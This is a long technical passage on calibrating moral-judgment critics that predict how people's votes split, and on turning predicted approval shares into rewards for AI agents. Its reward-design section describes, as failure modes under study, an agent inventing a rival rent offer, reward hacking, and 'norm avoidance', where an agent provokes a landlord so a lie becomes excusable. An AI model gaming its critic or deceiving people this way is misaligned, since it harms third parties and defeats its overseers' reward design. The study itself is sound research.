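Classifiers trained on single labels are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which Lourie and colleagues applied to all their critics, was the simplest remedy and often the most effective. If $T$ is the positive constant that divides a model's outputs, the probabilities become

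$$q_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 moves them further apart. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, scaling doesn't affect accuracy, because the top verdict stays the same.

Suppose a critic outputs 0.9 for "wrong" on both the airport story, which 60% of people condemn, and a theft that everyone condemns. The average share of people who condemn them is 80%, and a temperature of about 1.58 lowers both outputs to 0.8. The outputs now match that average, but they are 20 points too high for the airport story and 20 points too low for the theft. A single temperature can't separate two stories with the same output. When there are only two verdicts, it also can't change which of two stories gets the more confident output.

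More flexible versions have a similar limit. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes one method that fits a temperature for each class and another that multiplies the outputs by a matrix. These could correct a critic that assigns blame to authors too often in general. But they use only the critic's outputs, so they can't recover a difference between stories that those outputs don't reflect.

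Baan and colleagues measured this limit on ChaosNLI. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very poor predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

To see what a realistically good result would look like, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used those shares as predictions. Two independent sets of such predictions had almost the same distribution of errors (KL divergence 0.004). RoBERTa's errors diverged from this reference by 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after.

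A temperature that suits one set of texts may also be wrong for another. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites earlier evidence that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the training data. A developer who fits $T$ on forum stories would therefore need to check it again on descriptions of what the agent does.

### Sampling error in the recorded shares

The recorded shares are themselves only estimates of opinion. If $N$ people vote independently and the true share is $p$, the standard error of the recorded share is

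$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

If the public is evenly divided, the recorded share for an anecdote with eight votes, the median number, has a standard error of about 0.18, so recorded shares of 0.32 and 0.68 would both be unremarkable. The table also gives the average gap between the recorded share and a critic's correct prediction of 0.5.

| Votes on the story | Standard error | Average gap for a perfect prediction |
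|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A perfect critic could therefore have a gap of 0.14 on eight-vote stories. The entropy of the recorded votes also can't be used directly as the floor for cross-entropy. On an evenly divided story, a critic that predicts the true share has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while the entropy of eight recorded votes averages only 0.63, because small samples tend to look more one-sided than the public is.

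### The BEST estimator

Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the score of an oracle given how the public would divide on each story but not which people voted. They call this estimate the BEST performance, short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus. The calculation needs only the vote counts.

Like the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, it treats the vote counts $n_i$ on story $i$ as a multinomial sample from the story's true shares $p_i$. The oracle's prediction is $p_i$ itself, so its cross-entropy on that story is

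$$-\sum_c \frac{n_{ic}}{N_i}\log p_{ic}.$$

The true shares $p_i$ are unknown, so the researchers assume that those of all stories come from one Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha$. They choose the $\alpha$ that makes the observed counts most probable, using the same formula as the Dirichlet-multinomial layer but with one set of parameters for the whole dataset. The fitted parameters, $\hat\alpha$, describe how divided the forum's stories typically are.

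They then combine this general knowledge with the votes on each story. The Dirichlet density is proportional to $\prod_c p_c^{\hat\alpha_c-1}$ and the probability of the votes to $\prod_c p_c^{n_c}$. Multiplying them adds the exponents, which gives another Dirichlet distribution:

$$p_i \mid n_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\hat\alpha+n_i).$$

Finally, the researchers draw a set of plausible shares for every story, treat those shares as the oracle's predictions, score them against the votes, and repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times. The average of these scores is the BEST score. The same procedure works for accuracy, F1 and most other measures.

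For cross-entropy, the average also has an exact formula. Suppose there are two verdicts and the fitted parameters are (1, 1), so that every share is equally likely before anyone votes. After the 6 to 4 vote on the airport story, the parameters are (7, 5). The oracle's expected penalty on each "wrong" vote is $\tfrac17+\tfrac18+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{11}=0.57$. On each "not wrong" vote, it is higher by $\tfrac15+\tfrac16$, which brings it to 0.94. The weighted average is 0.72. The entropy of the recorded votes is lower, at 0.67, because that calculation assumes the true share is exactly 60%. Seven unanimous votes would give an expected penalty of 0.125 instead of zero, which allows for dissenters who didn't vote.

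Lourie and colleagues checked the method on simulated data in which they knew the oracle's real score. With vote counts like those of the Anecdotes, the estimate of cross-entropy was off by 0.1%. The error was 1.1% with only three votes per item and 0.4% when the true shares came from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions instead of a single one. An error of 1% would change the estimate for the Anecdotes by less than 0.01, which is far too small to explain the results below.

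These simulations don't test the assumption that people vote independently, which may not hold on the forum. If early comments sway a thread, BEST counts the swing as part of the story's true share, although no critic could predict it from the text. The best attainable score is then somewhat worse than BEST. The method also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict, which is doubtful because posts whose authors are cleared tend to score higher on the forum.

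### How far the Scruples critics fall short

On the test Anecdotes, the best critic had a cross-entropy of 1.030 and the estimated oracle 0.742. This means the critic gave a typical vote on an anecdote a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.48 for the oracle. On the test Dilemmas, the best critic had a cross-entropy of 0.566 and the oracle 0.498, which correspond to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.61. On the development Anecdotes, soft labels lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy by 0.016, only about 5% of the 0.308 gap between the majority-label critic and the oracle.

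A fixed guess gives another useful comparison. Giving every anecdote the forum's overall vote shares would cost about 1.13, assuming that those shares also hold for the average story. RoBERTa with soft labels scored 1.027 on the development set, which is only about a quarter of the way from this guess to the oracle's 0.735. On the Dilemmas, a fixed guess of 0.5 costs 0.693, and RoBERTa covered over 60% of the distance. (Lourie and colleagues list 1.609 for a baseline that predicts the class frequencies of the Anecdotes. That is the score for giving all five verdicts equal probability, so it looks too high.)

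The contrast supports their explanation that the critics perform worse on long, complicated stories than on basic moral judgments. The Anecdotes contain several people, actions and excuses, while each side of a dilemma is a short phrase.

BEST also estimates the oracle's F1 on the test Anecdotes at 0.707. The score is below 1 because small samples sometimes give a story the "wrong" majority label. People scored 0.490 and RoBERTa about 0.30. The human score is a poor target for a critic because one person's verdict doesn't show how other people's verdicts will divide.

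### Language models on forum dilemmas

Newer language models understand long stories much better than RoBERTa does. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models released by early 2025 could also reproduce the split in human judgments. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

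The researchers started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept only votes that the post's author was or wasn't at fault. Language models are trained on much of Reddit, so the researchers tried to prevent them from recalling threads or recognising the forum's style. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's typical language, asked it three times whether the rewritten post came from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never identified. This makes memorisation less likely to affect the results, but the commenters voted on the original posts while the models judged the rewritten ones, so some of the mismatch could come from details that the rewriting removed.

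Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, answering "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and giving a reason. The researchers then measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. They ran the models at temperatures of 0 and 1. Temperature is the same constant $T$ as before, applied here to the choice of each word. At 0, a model nearly always repeats its top answer.

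| Method | Average gap, temperature 0 | Average gap, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of all the models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Personas with inferred traits | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Russo and colleagues summarise the best single models' gap as 0.25. Their dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from nearly even splits to nearly unanimous votes, so we can work out how simple strategies would score. A critic that answered 0.5 for every dilemma would have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would a single-verdict critic that always picked the majority's side with complete certainty. The best single models did about as well as these two critics, and the panel did slightly better.

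The gap was small when people agreed and grew as they disagreed more. On the most evenly split dilemmas, it reached 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel. Even the best models often repeated the same answer on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Neither kind of persona prompt beat the better GPT models without personas. One had the model answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender, drawn from what commenters had disclosed. The other used scores for age, gender and political leaning, inferred from the forums where commenters had posted. This result is consistent with the evidence that demographic details do little to predict how an individual will vote.

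The panel used each model once, then picked one at random for each further answer. It probably did better because the models tend toward different judgments, so mixing them creates some of the disagreement that each lacks alone. But that disagreement comes from differences between AI developers' products and may not resemble disagreement among the public.

### Sampling values to reproduce disagreement

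Russo and colleagues suspected that the models answered too uniformly because they considered too few values. They sorted the values mentioned in the human and model explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Their remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, varies the values in the prompt. It first counts how often people mention each value across the dataset, giving a distribution $G_0$. For each topic $t$, it then fits a distribution

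$$G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0), \qquad \alpha=10,$$

which can depart moderately from the overall one. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, the method draws 32 profiles from the topic's distribution, each with a few weighted values, such as honesty and compassion. The model judges the dilemma once with each profile, and the 32 verdicts form the predicted split.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the panel to 8 with the profiles. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5. Profiles built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so varying the prompts alone was not enough.

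A gap of 8 points is far better than a fixed guess could achieve, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers took the value frequencies from people's explanations of the same dilemmas they used for testing. The method might do worse on a topic for which nobody has written explanations. The figure of 5 points is also surprisingly low, since chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points on an evenly split dilemma if a model had exactly the right probabilities and gave 32 independent answers.

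The result does suggest that two systems can agree on verdicts for different reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) found this more directly in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They collected new verdicts and reasons from people and from frontier and open models on 500 items adapted from ETHICS, an earlier moral benchmark. The models often agreed with the majority label but gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and whether an excuse was relevant. A critic that reaches the right verdict for a different reason could disagree with people on a new story where the two reasons support different verdicts.

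### Indecision about who gets a kidney

Studies of organ allocation give people and models the same structured choices, so their answers are easier to compare than verdicts on rewritten forum posts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers gave each model the same 14 choices 60 times and compared the results with earlier human data.

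People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models listed in the comparison did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. In a further test with scenarios designed to be controversial, most models often favoured the patient that the majority of people had rejected. Making the models' answers more varied would therefore not have been enough, since their leading choice sometimes differed from the majority's.

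The researchers also added an option to flip a coin. People used it regularly, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". A person who feels torn may choose the coin, but a split vote doesn't measure this indecision, because ten people who each feel certain may still divide five to five.

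Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. With the coin-flip option available, Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a small neural network trained only on these data. The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin, but over 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

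The researchers conclude that fine-tuning taught the models to express indecision but not when to express it, a limit similar to that of temperature scaling. Their figures don't establish this conclusion. Suppose that on every choice, a quarter of people would flip a coin. A model that flipped at the same rate, but independently of what each person did, would miss three quarters of the human coin flips. To distinguish poor calibration from the difficulty of predicting individuals, the researchers would need many people's answers to the same choice.

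*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), by three members of the team, tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Seven were run both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney. One had a habit that could cause kidney failure, such as heavy drinking, and the other did not. In the human data, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient, and the rest preferred a random choice.

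Most models chose the random option in nearly every response. Configurations with extended reasoning favoured the patient without the habit 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for configurations without extended reasoning. The earlier finding was that models avoid the coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the scenario, because the two patients here were identical apart from the habit. They got similar results when they reworded the random option.

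A model that always recommends a lottery is no closer to the human split than one that always picks the same patient. In both studies, the models' answers were concentrated on one option, while people's were spread out. The newer models matched people's average rating of whether the patient was responsible for the habit (4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale). A critic tested only on that question would score very well, but its recommendations would differ sharply from most people's.

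### Ways of asking for a distribution

In all of these comparisons, the researchers asked models for individual verdicts and counted the answers, which may underestimate what the models know about public opinion. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared this general approach with others, using surveys of political and cultural opinions and ratings of how much people wanted to read various books.

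They obtained distributions in three ways. First, they used the probability the model assigned to each answer as its next token, or unit of text. Second, they had the model write a sequence of 30 answers, as if 30 people had responded. Third, they had it state the percentages directly. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
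|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

Stated percentages were best for every model. Raw token probabilities were worse than giving all answers equal probability, which scored 0.363. They were also unreliable when the researchers told a model a biased coin's chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities didn't match the chance it had been given, but its stated percentages and its sequences did much better.

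Temperature scaling halved GPT-4's error, which means much of that error came from overconfidence that one constant could correct. It barely helped Llama 3. A very high temperature would have produced equal probabilities and a score of 0.363, which is better than Llama 3's score after scaling, so the temperature used for Llama 3 wasn't the best one for these questions.

The sequences are at a disadvantage because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. This could explain part of the difference for GPT-4, but probably not for Claude 3 Opus, whose error rose by 44%. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution of opinion better than they can sample from it. For the same reason, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for its measurements.

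A model's probabilities for individual verdicts can also shift for irrelevant reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated text to posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Qwen3-4B, a small model, initially gave "author at fault" an average probability of 49%. Neutral text reduced this to 22%, and negative text reduced it to 12%. GPT-4.1's probabilities stayed within about one percentage point, but it gave only 6% to "author at fault" and 87% to "not at fault". About 30% of votes on the forum as a whole blame the post's author alone, so GPT-4.1's stability doesn't mean its probabilities match the votes.

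Asking a critic for percentages also takes only one response per action, while the Moral Dilemma Dataset's method takes 32 and still leaves sampling error. The question should be about other people, such as what share of forum users would blame the author. It should not be about how confident the model is in its own verdict, because Lail's dice experiment found such answers uninformative. None of the comparisons of stated percentages used moral dilemmas, so their advantage there is untested.

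The best method may also depend on how the model was trained. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated and sampled distributions on nine behavioural science tasks. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it, but models trained on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for percentages. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on individual votes should therefore test the same kind of output that the agent's reward will use.

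## Turning predicted votes into a reward

After training a critic to predict votes, a developer still has to decide how the predictions should affect what the agent does. If 55% of people would accept an action, the developer can permit it, reduce its reward, forbid it or have the agent ask somebody first, and each choice leads to a different agent. Researchers have used moral critics to steer agents through text games, which shows how this step works in practice, though they didn't train those critics to predict how votes divide.

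### What the critics in text games learned

The agent that Hendrycks and colleagues built for their annotated games estimates a value $Q(c,a)$, the future reward it expects from taking action $a$ in context $c$. Their critic receives the action alone, as a short sentence such as "I take lamp.", and returns a score $f(a)$ for how immoral it is. Hendrycks and colleagues then change the value to

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau].$$

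The penalty $\gamma$ is 10, which is large enough to act as a ban. The threshold $\tau$ is set at 0.39 so that the critic wrongly flags 10% of the harmless actions in a sample from the games. An action that scores 0.40 gets the full penalty, even though one that scores 0.38 gets none.

The critic learned from ETHICS, a benchmark introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) and designed to contain only clear cases. Crowd workers wrote short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The researchers also took longer stories from a Reddit forum like the one behind Scruples, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, a rule that would exclude the story about the friend's affair, with its 7 to 8 vote.

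A critic trained this way has no examples of actions that half of people object to, so its middling scores reflect model uncertainty. The ETHICS paper tested whether this uncertainty is at least higher for contentious stories, using about 1,000 that had split the forum's users. RoBERTa was more uncertain about a contentious story than about a clear one 69% of the time. The figures for two other models were 58% and 56%, where chance would give 50%.

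That helps explain why the text-game agent did worse when the researchers replaced the flag with the graded penalty $\gamma f(a)$. An action scoring 0.35 then loses 3.5 points instead of none, and an action scoring 0.45 loses 4.5 instead of 10. The change therefore penalized harmless actions that the critic had misjudged and reduced the penalty for suspicious ones. This is a good reason not to use an unreliable critic's confidence as a penalty, but the researchers didn't test vote shares.

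GALAD (Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation), the agent that Ammanabrolu and colleagues built with Delphi, uses a graded score more successfully. A small language model learns to suggest actions from records of people and programs playing other games. Each example contributes

$$L = \lambda\,\bigl(1-P(\text{bad}\mid c,a)\bigr)\,L_{\text{seq}},$$

where $L_{\text{seq}}$ is the ordinary loss for learning to suggest that action. An example that Delphi considers 90% likely to be bad therefore counts a tenth as much as a harmless one. The agent then learns which suggestions earn game reward, without consulting Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and would be too slow to run at every step.

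Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD caused 25% less harm than the agent of Hendrycks and colleagues, with harm divided by progress through the games (0.33 against 0.44). Without that division, harm fell by 15%, from 1.48 to 1.26. They also report 4% higher completion, but compared with a version of the older agent that had the same extra training games. That version's harm was 2.16, so on equal data GALAD's reduction in harm is larger than the reported 25%. When the researchers also subtracted the judgment of a smaller version of Delphi from the reward, harm rose to 1.53 and completion fell by about a third.

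Delphi's labels don't give vote shares either. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, describe its training set as 1.7 million judgments from five datasets, including Scruples, and its output as a label of good, neutral or bad. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, lists four of these sources, without Scruples, and uses the crowd workers' judgments unchanged. The probability of "bad" is thus Delphi's confidence in that label. If its data contain conflicting judgments of similar acts, that confidence may partly reflect how divided people are, but only as a by-product.

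Newer work still filters out disagreement. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discards training records on which the crowd workers lacked consensus. It uses the remaining records to train classifiers for harms such as deception and killing, which then steer agents in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games. During play, the method blends a trained agent's action probabilities with the classifiers' probabilities, without changing the agent itself. With equal weights, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100, and game points fell from 29.7 to 15.6. An older agent, trained with a thresholded penalty like the one above, scored 27.7 points with 106 violations. The older agent's trade-off looks better on these totals, though the new method needs no retraining and can target one kind of harm at a time.

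### Rules for an approval share

Let $p$ now be the approval share, the fraction of people who would find an action acceptable, and count each vote as 1 for approval and 0 for condemnation. A developer could convert $p$ into a reward in at least six ways.

| Rule | Score or decision |
|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 1 if $p>0.5$, otherwise 0 |
| Share | $p$ |
| Lower quantile at level $u$ | 0 if $1-p\ge u$, otherwise 1 |
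| Variance penalty | $p-k\,p(1-p)$ |
| Hard constraint | Forbid the action if $p<t$ |
| Deferral | Ask a person if $p$ is near the middle, or if the critic is unsure of $p$ |

The quantile rule sorts the votes from worst to best and takes the one a fraction $u$ of the way along. At $u=0.5$ this is the majority verdict, and at $u=1/3$ an action needs more than two thirds of the votes in its favor. A distributional critic can support every rule in the table, whereas a single-verdict critic supports only the first, the majority verdict.

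Suppose an agent is negotiating a lower rent for its user. Action A hints at a cheaper flat that the user hasn't seriously considered, action B mentions the user's record of paying on time, and action C invents a rival offer. The task rewards and approval shares below are made up, and each total is the task reward plus the critic's score.

| | B | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
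| Approval share | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total with majority verdict | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Total with share | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| Total with variance penalty, $k=2$ | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Total with 0.01 quantile | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If only A and B are available, the majority critic leads the agent to A and the share critic leads it to B. Each action has majority support, so the majority critic scores them equally, the task reward determines the choice, and the 45% who object to A have no influence. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik treat moral disagreement as meaningful rather than as annotator error, and warn that majority labels can obscure minority perspectives in this way.

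If only B and C are available, the results reverse. The majority critic scores C at 0, so the agent takes B. The share critic scores C at 0.45, and C's higher task reward outweighs its lower share score, so the agent invents the rival offer even though 55% of people would condemn it. A share score only reduces the reward for a condemned action, so an agent will still take that action if the task reward is high enough.

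Raising the weight $\lambda$ on the critic's score increases the task reward required for C to be chosen. With the share critic, B beats C once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.4, but for any fixed $\lambda$, a large enough task reward would still make C win. No value of $\lambda$ corrects the majority critic's choice between A and B, because that critic gives them equal scores, which stay equal when multiplied by $\lambda$.

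The rules also respond differently to prediction errors. On forum dilemmas, the best method that Russo and colleagues tested missed the human share by 8 percentage points on average. An error of that size could move C's predicted share from 0.45 to 0.53. C's total would then rise from 1.95 to 2.03 under the share rule, but from 1.5 to 2.5 under the majority rule, making it the agent's first choice. Training tends to make this worse, since an agent that tries many actions will find some that the critic wrongly scores just above 0.5.

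### Forbidding an action

The developer can instead set a hard constraint that forbids every action with an approval share below 0.5, and score the remaining actions by their share. The agent then can't choose C, no matter how much reward it would earn, and it prefers B to A. In both comparisons it chooses the more widely accepted action. But the constraint keeps the majority rule's weakness at the boundary, because the agent could still choose C if the critic predicted an approval share of 0.51.

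*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) contrasts two earlier designs. One turns a moral judgment into a number and combines it with the task reward. The other has the agent comply with norms first and pursue reward within those limits. The second design needs a fallback for when every available action breaks a norm. With predicted votes, the natural fallback is the action with the highest predicted share of approving votes.

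Constraints can also lead to what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. It is related to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In norm avoidance, the agent gets around the norm, for example by creating circumstances in which it no longer applies. The rental agent might provoke the landlord into a rude reply, after which more people would excuse a lie. The critic's prediction for the lie could then be accurate, so to catch the problem it would have to judge the provocation as well.

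If a developer adds the predicted approval $p$ to the reward at every step, each harmless move earns nearly one point, and an agent can collect more by making a hundred pointless moves than by finishing its task. Subtracting $1-p$ at each step instead avoids this, because a harmless move then earns almost nothing. Both versions rank the actions available at any one step in the same order.

### Two ways for caution to go wrong

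The variance penalty is meant to make an agent avoid contested actions. In the example it does so, since B wins with 1.66. But consider the critic's scores on their own. With $k=2$, action C gets

$$0.45-2(0.45)(0.55)=-0.045,$$

while an act that everyone condemns gets 0. All else being equal, an agent trained on this score would prefer the universally condemned act to the one that 45% of people accept.

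The error comes from $p(1-p)$, which is zero whenever people agree, whether they think an act is fine or terrible. With $k=2$, the score is lowest, at −0.125, for an act that a quarter of people accept. Keeping $k$ at 1 or below prevents the reversal. At $k=1$ the score is $p^2$, which is lower than $p$ for contested acts but never ranks a less accepted act above a more accepted one. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, $k\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, causes the reversal at any positive $k$. Even at $k=0.5$, any act with an approval share above zero but below 20% scores worse than one that everybody condemns.

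A very low quantile fails for a different reason. At $u=0.01$, an action scores 0 if 1% of voters condemn it, which gives that 1% a veto. In the rental example, all three actions score 0, including the one that 95% of people accept. This extreme caution leaves the critic with no influence on the choice, so the agent takes C, which has the highest task reward.

Careless votes alone could trigger the veto. If 2% of annotators choose at random between two verdicts, about 1% of the votes will be against even an act that every attentive person accepts. A level of 0.1 would work better here, since B would keep its full score and the other two would get nothing. The veto does respond to a real concern, that a small group may see a harm most people miss. Jury learning addresses that concern more directly by giving seats to the people affected, rather than a veto to any 1% who object.

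### Which uncertainty to penalise

The variance of a single vote has two parts, which the Dirichlet-multinomial critic can separate. Suppose its parameters add up to $S$ and its average predicted share is $m$. The variance of the next vote is then

$$m(1-m)=\frac{S}{S+1}\,m(1-m)+\frac{1}{S+1}\,m(1-m).$$

The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among people. The second is the variance of the share, which measures model uncertainty. The table applies the equation to the two critics that predict 60% condemnation for the airport story.

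| Parameters (wrong, not wrong) | Variance of one vote | Disagreement | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.022 |
| (60, 40) | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.002 |

The variance penalty described above uses the total variance, so it treats these two critics alike, even though the first is nine times as uncertain about the share. In both cases, nearly all of the penalty would come from disagreement.

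A safety penalty should target model uncertainty rather than disagreement among people. Training an agent amounts to a search for high-scoring actions, and where the critic is uncertain, the search is likely to find actions that score too high by mistake. But if 60% of people condemn the man, an approval share of 0.4 is correct and has already lowered his score. A developer may still want extra caution about contested acts, perhaps because the agent serves people on both sides. That is a decision about values, which the developer can make openly by raising $\lambda$ or using $p^2$.

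One suitable penalty is to use a lower quantile of the approval share, instead of a lower quantile of the vote, as the score. With parameters (6, 4), the critic predicts a 10% chance that approval is below about 0.21. For (60, 40), the figure is 0.34. Using these quantiles lowers the uncertain prediction much further than the confident one. The scores always lie between 0 and 1, so no action can score below one that the critic predicts with certainty everyone will condemn, and 1% of voters can't force the score to zero.

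This works only if the sum of the parameters is lower for unfamiliar stories, which Lourie and colleagues didn't test. Several separately trained critics could provide a check, since differences among their predictions also indicate model uncertainty. But critics that learned from the same votes may all make the same mistake.

### A pessimistic reward

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a reward model on human judgments and then train a language model to maximise the reward model's score. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask which single number should replace a reward $r$ when the developer has only a distribution $P$ over its possible values.

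Their answer imagines an adversary who may replace $P$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for moving away from $P$, at a price $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\inf_Q\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

If changes to $P$ are heavily penalized, the adversary leaves it alone and the result is the average reward, while if they are barely penalized, it is the worst possible reward. When $P$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The average, the worst case and the variance penalty are therefore all special cases of one rule.

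Now let $r$ be a single vote, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The formula reduces to

$$\tilde r(p)=-\beta\log\bigl(1-p\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})\bigr).$$

For action C with $\beta=0.5$, the adversary lowers approval from 45% to about 10%. Adding the penalty of 0.147 for this change gives a pessimistic reward of 0.246. The pessimistic reward is 0.861 for B and 0.323 for A.

This formula only rescales $p$, rising steadily from 0 when nobody approves to 1 when everybody does, so it can't change the order of two actions that differ only in their approval shares. It changes how approval trades off against task reward, but not by enough to stop the rental agent from inventing an offer. C's task reward is 0.7 higher than B's, and no value of $\beta$ makes their scores differ by more than about 0.62. The formula also gives the same results for the (6, 4) and (60, 40) critics, because both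 predict the same share.

The derivation also explains why the variance penalty misfired. Subtracting $2p(1-p)$ is correct for normally distributed votes with $\beta=0.25$, but these votes can only be 0 or 1. The exact formula gives C a score of 0.146, where the approximation gave −0.045. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten reward models, eight of which rate a response highly while two flag it. With a small $\beta$, the approximation falls below the lowest of the ten scores, although no distribution over those scores can have a mean that low.

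Pessimism is useful when the uncertainty is about the share of people who approve instead of about a single vote. For the airport story with $\beta=0.25$, the (6, 4) critic gives a pessimistic approval of about 0.36 and the (60, 40) critic gives 0.40, so the less certain critic produces a lower reward. This is closer to what Hahami and colleagues intended, since they say that the variance helps only if it tracks the model's own ignorance. They add that the usual training loss undermines this by turning a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same hard label, which is also the objection to majority labels.

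For simplicity, the paper sets $\beta$ equal to the coefficient that already keeps the language model close to its starting point during training, so the developer has no extra constant to tune. The paper acknowledges that the two coefficients serve different purposes. There is no obvious reason why the caution appropriate to a poor critic should match the freedom a developer wants to give the agent.

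### When to ask a person

Deferral is attractive for actions such as A and C, where the predicted share is close to a half. What the agent gains depends on why it is asking. If $n$ more people vote on an action, the critic's variance about the share falls on average to

$$\frac{S}{S+n}$$

of what it was. Ten votes halve it for the (6, 4) critic but reduce it by only 9% for the (60, 40) critic. Asking a random sample of people is therefore worthwhile mainly when the model is uncertain.

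When the model confidently predicts that people will disagree, the agent should instead consult somebody entitled to decide. The user could say whether they want to hint at the cheaper flat, although the landlord might reasonably object to the user making that decision. *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, by Shi, Fang and colleagues, takes a related approach. Its agent plays the games of Hendrycks and colleagues and learns a particular person's values from a small amount of feedback. When the model is unsure of its prediction, a more capable critic may be enough. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that uses a stronger language model for cases that are hard for the reward model.

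A developer can't run the agent this way with a critic trained only on clear cases. At RoBERTa's 69%, the agent would often ask about actions that nobody disputes and go ahead with ones that split opinion. Deferral during training would also require many answers. The agents in the text games train for 15,000 steps, so even a rule that defers on 5% of steps would require 750 answers for each game environment. Deferral is more practical after training, with one of the other rules providing the reward until then.

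### Counting objectors and measuring harm

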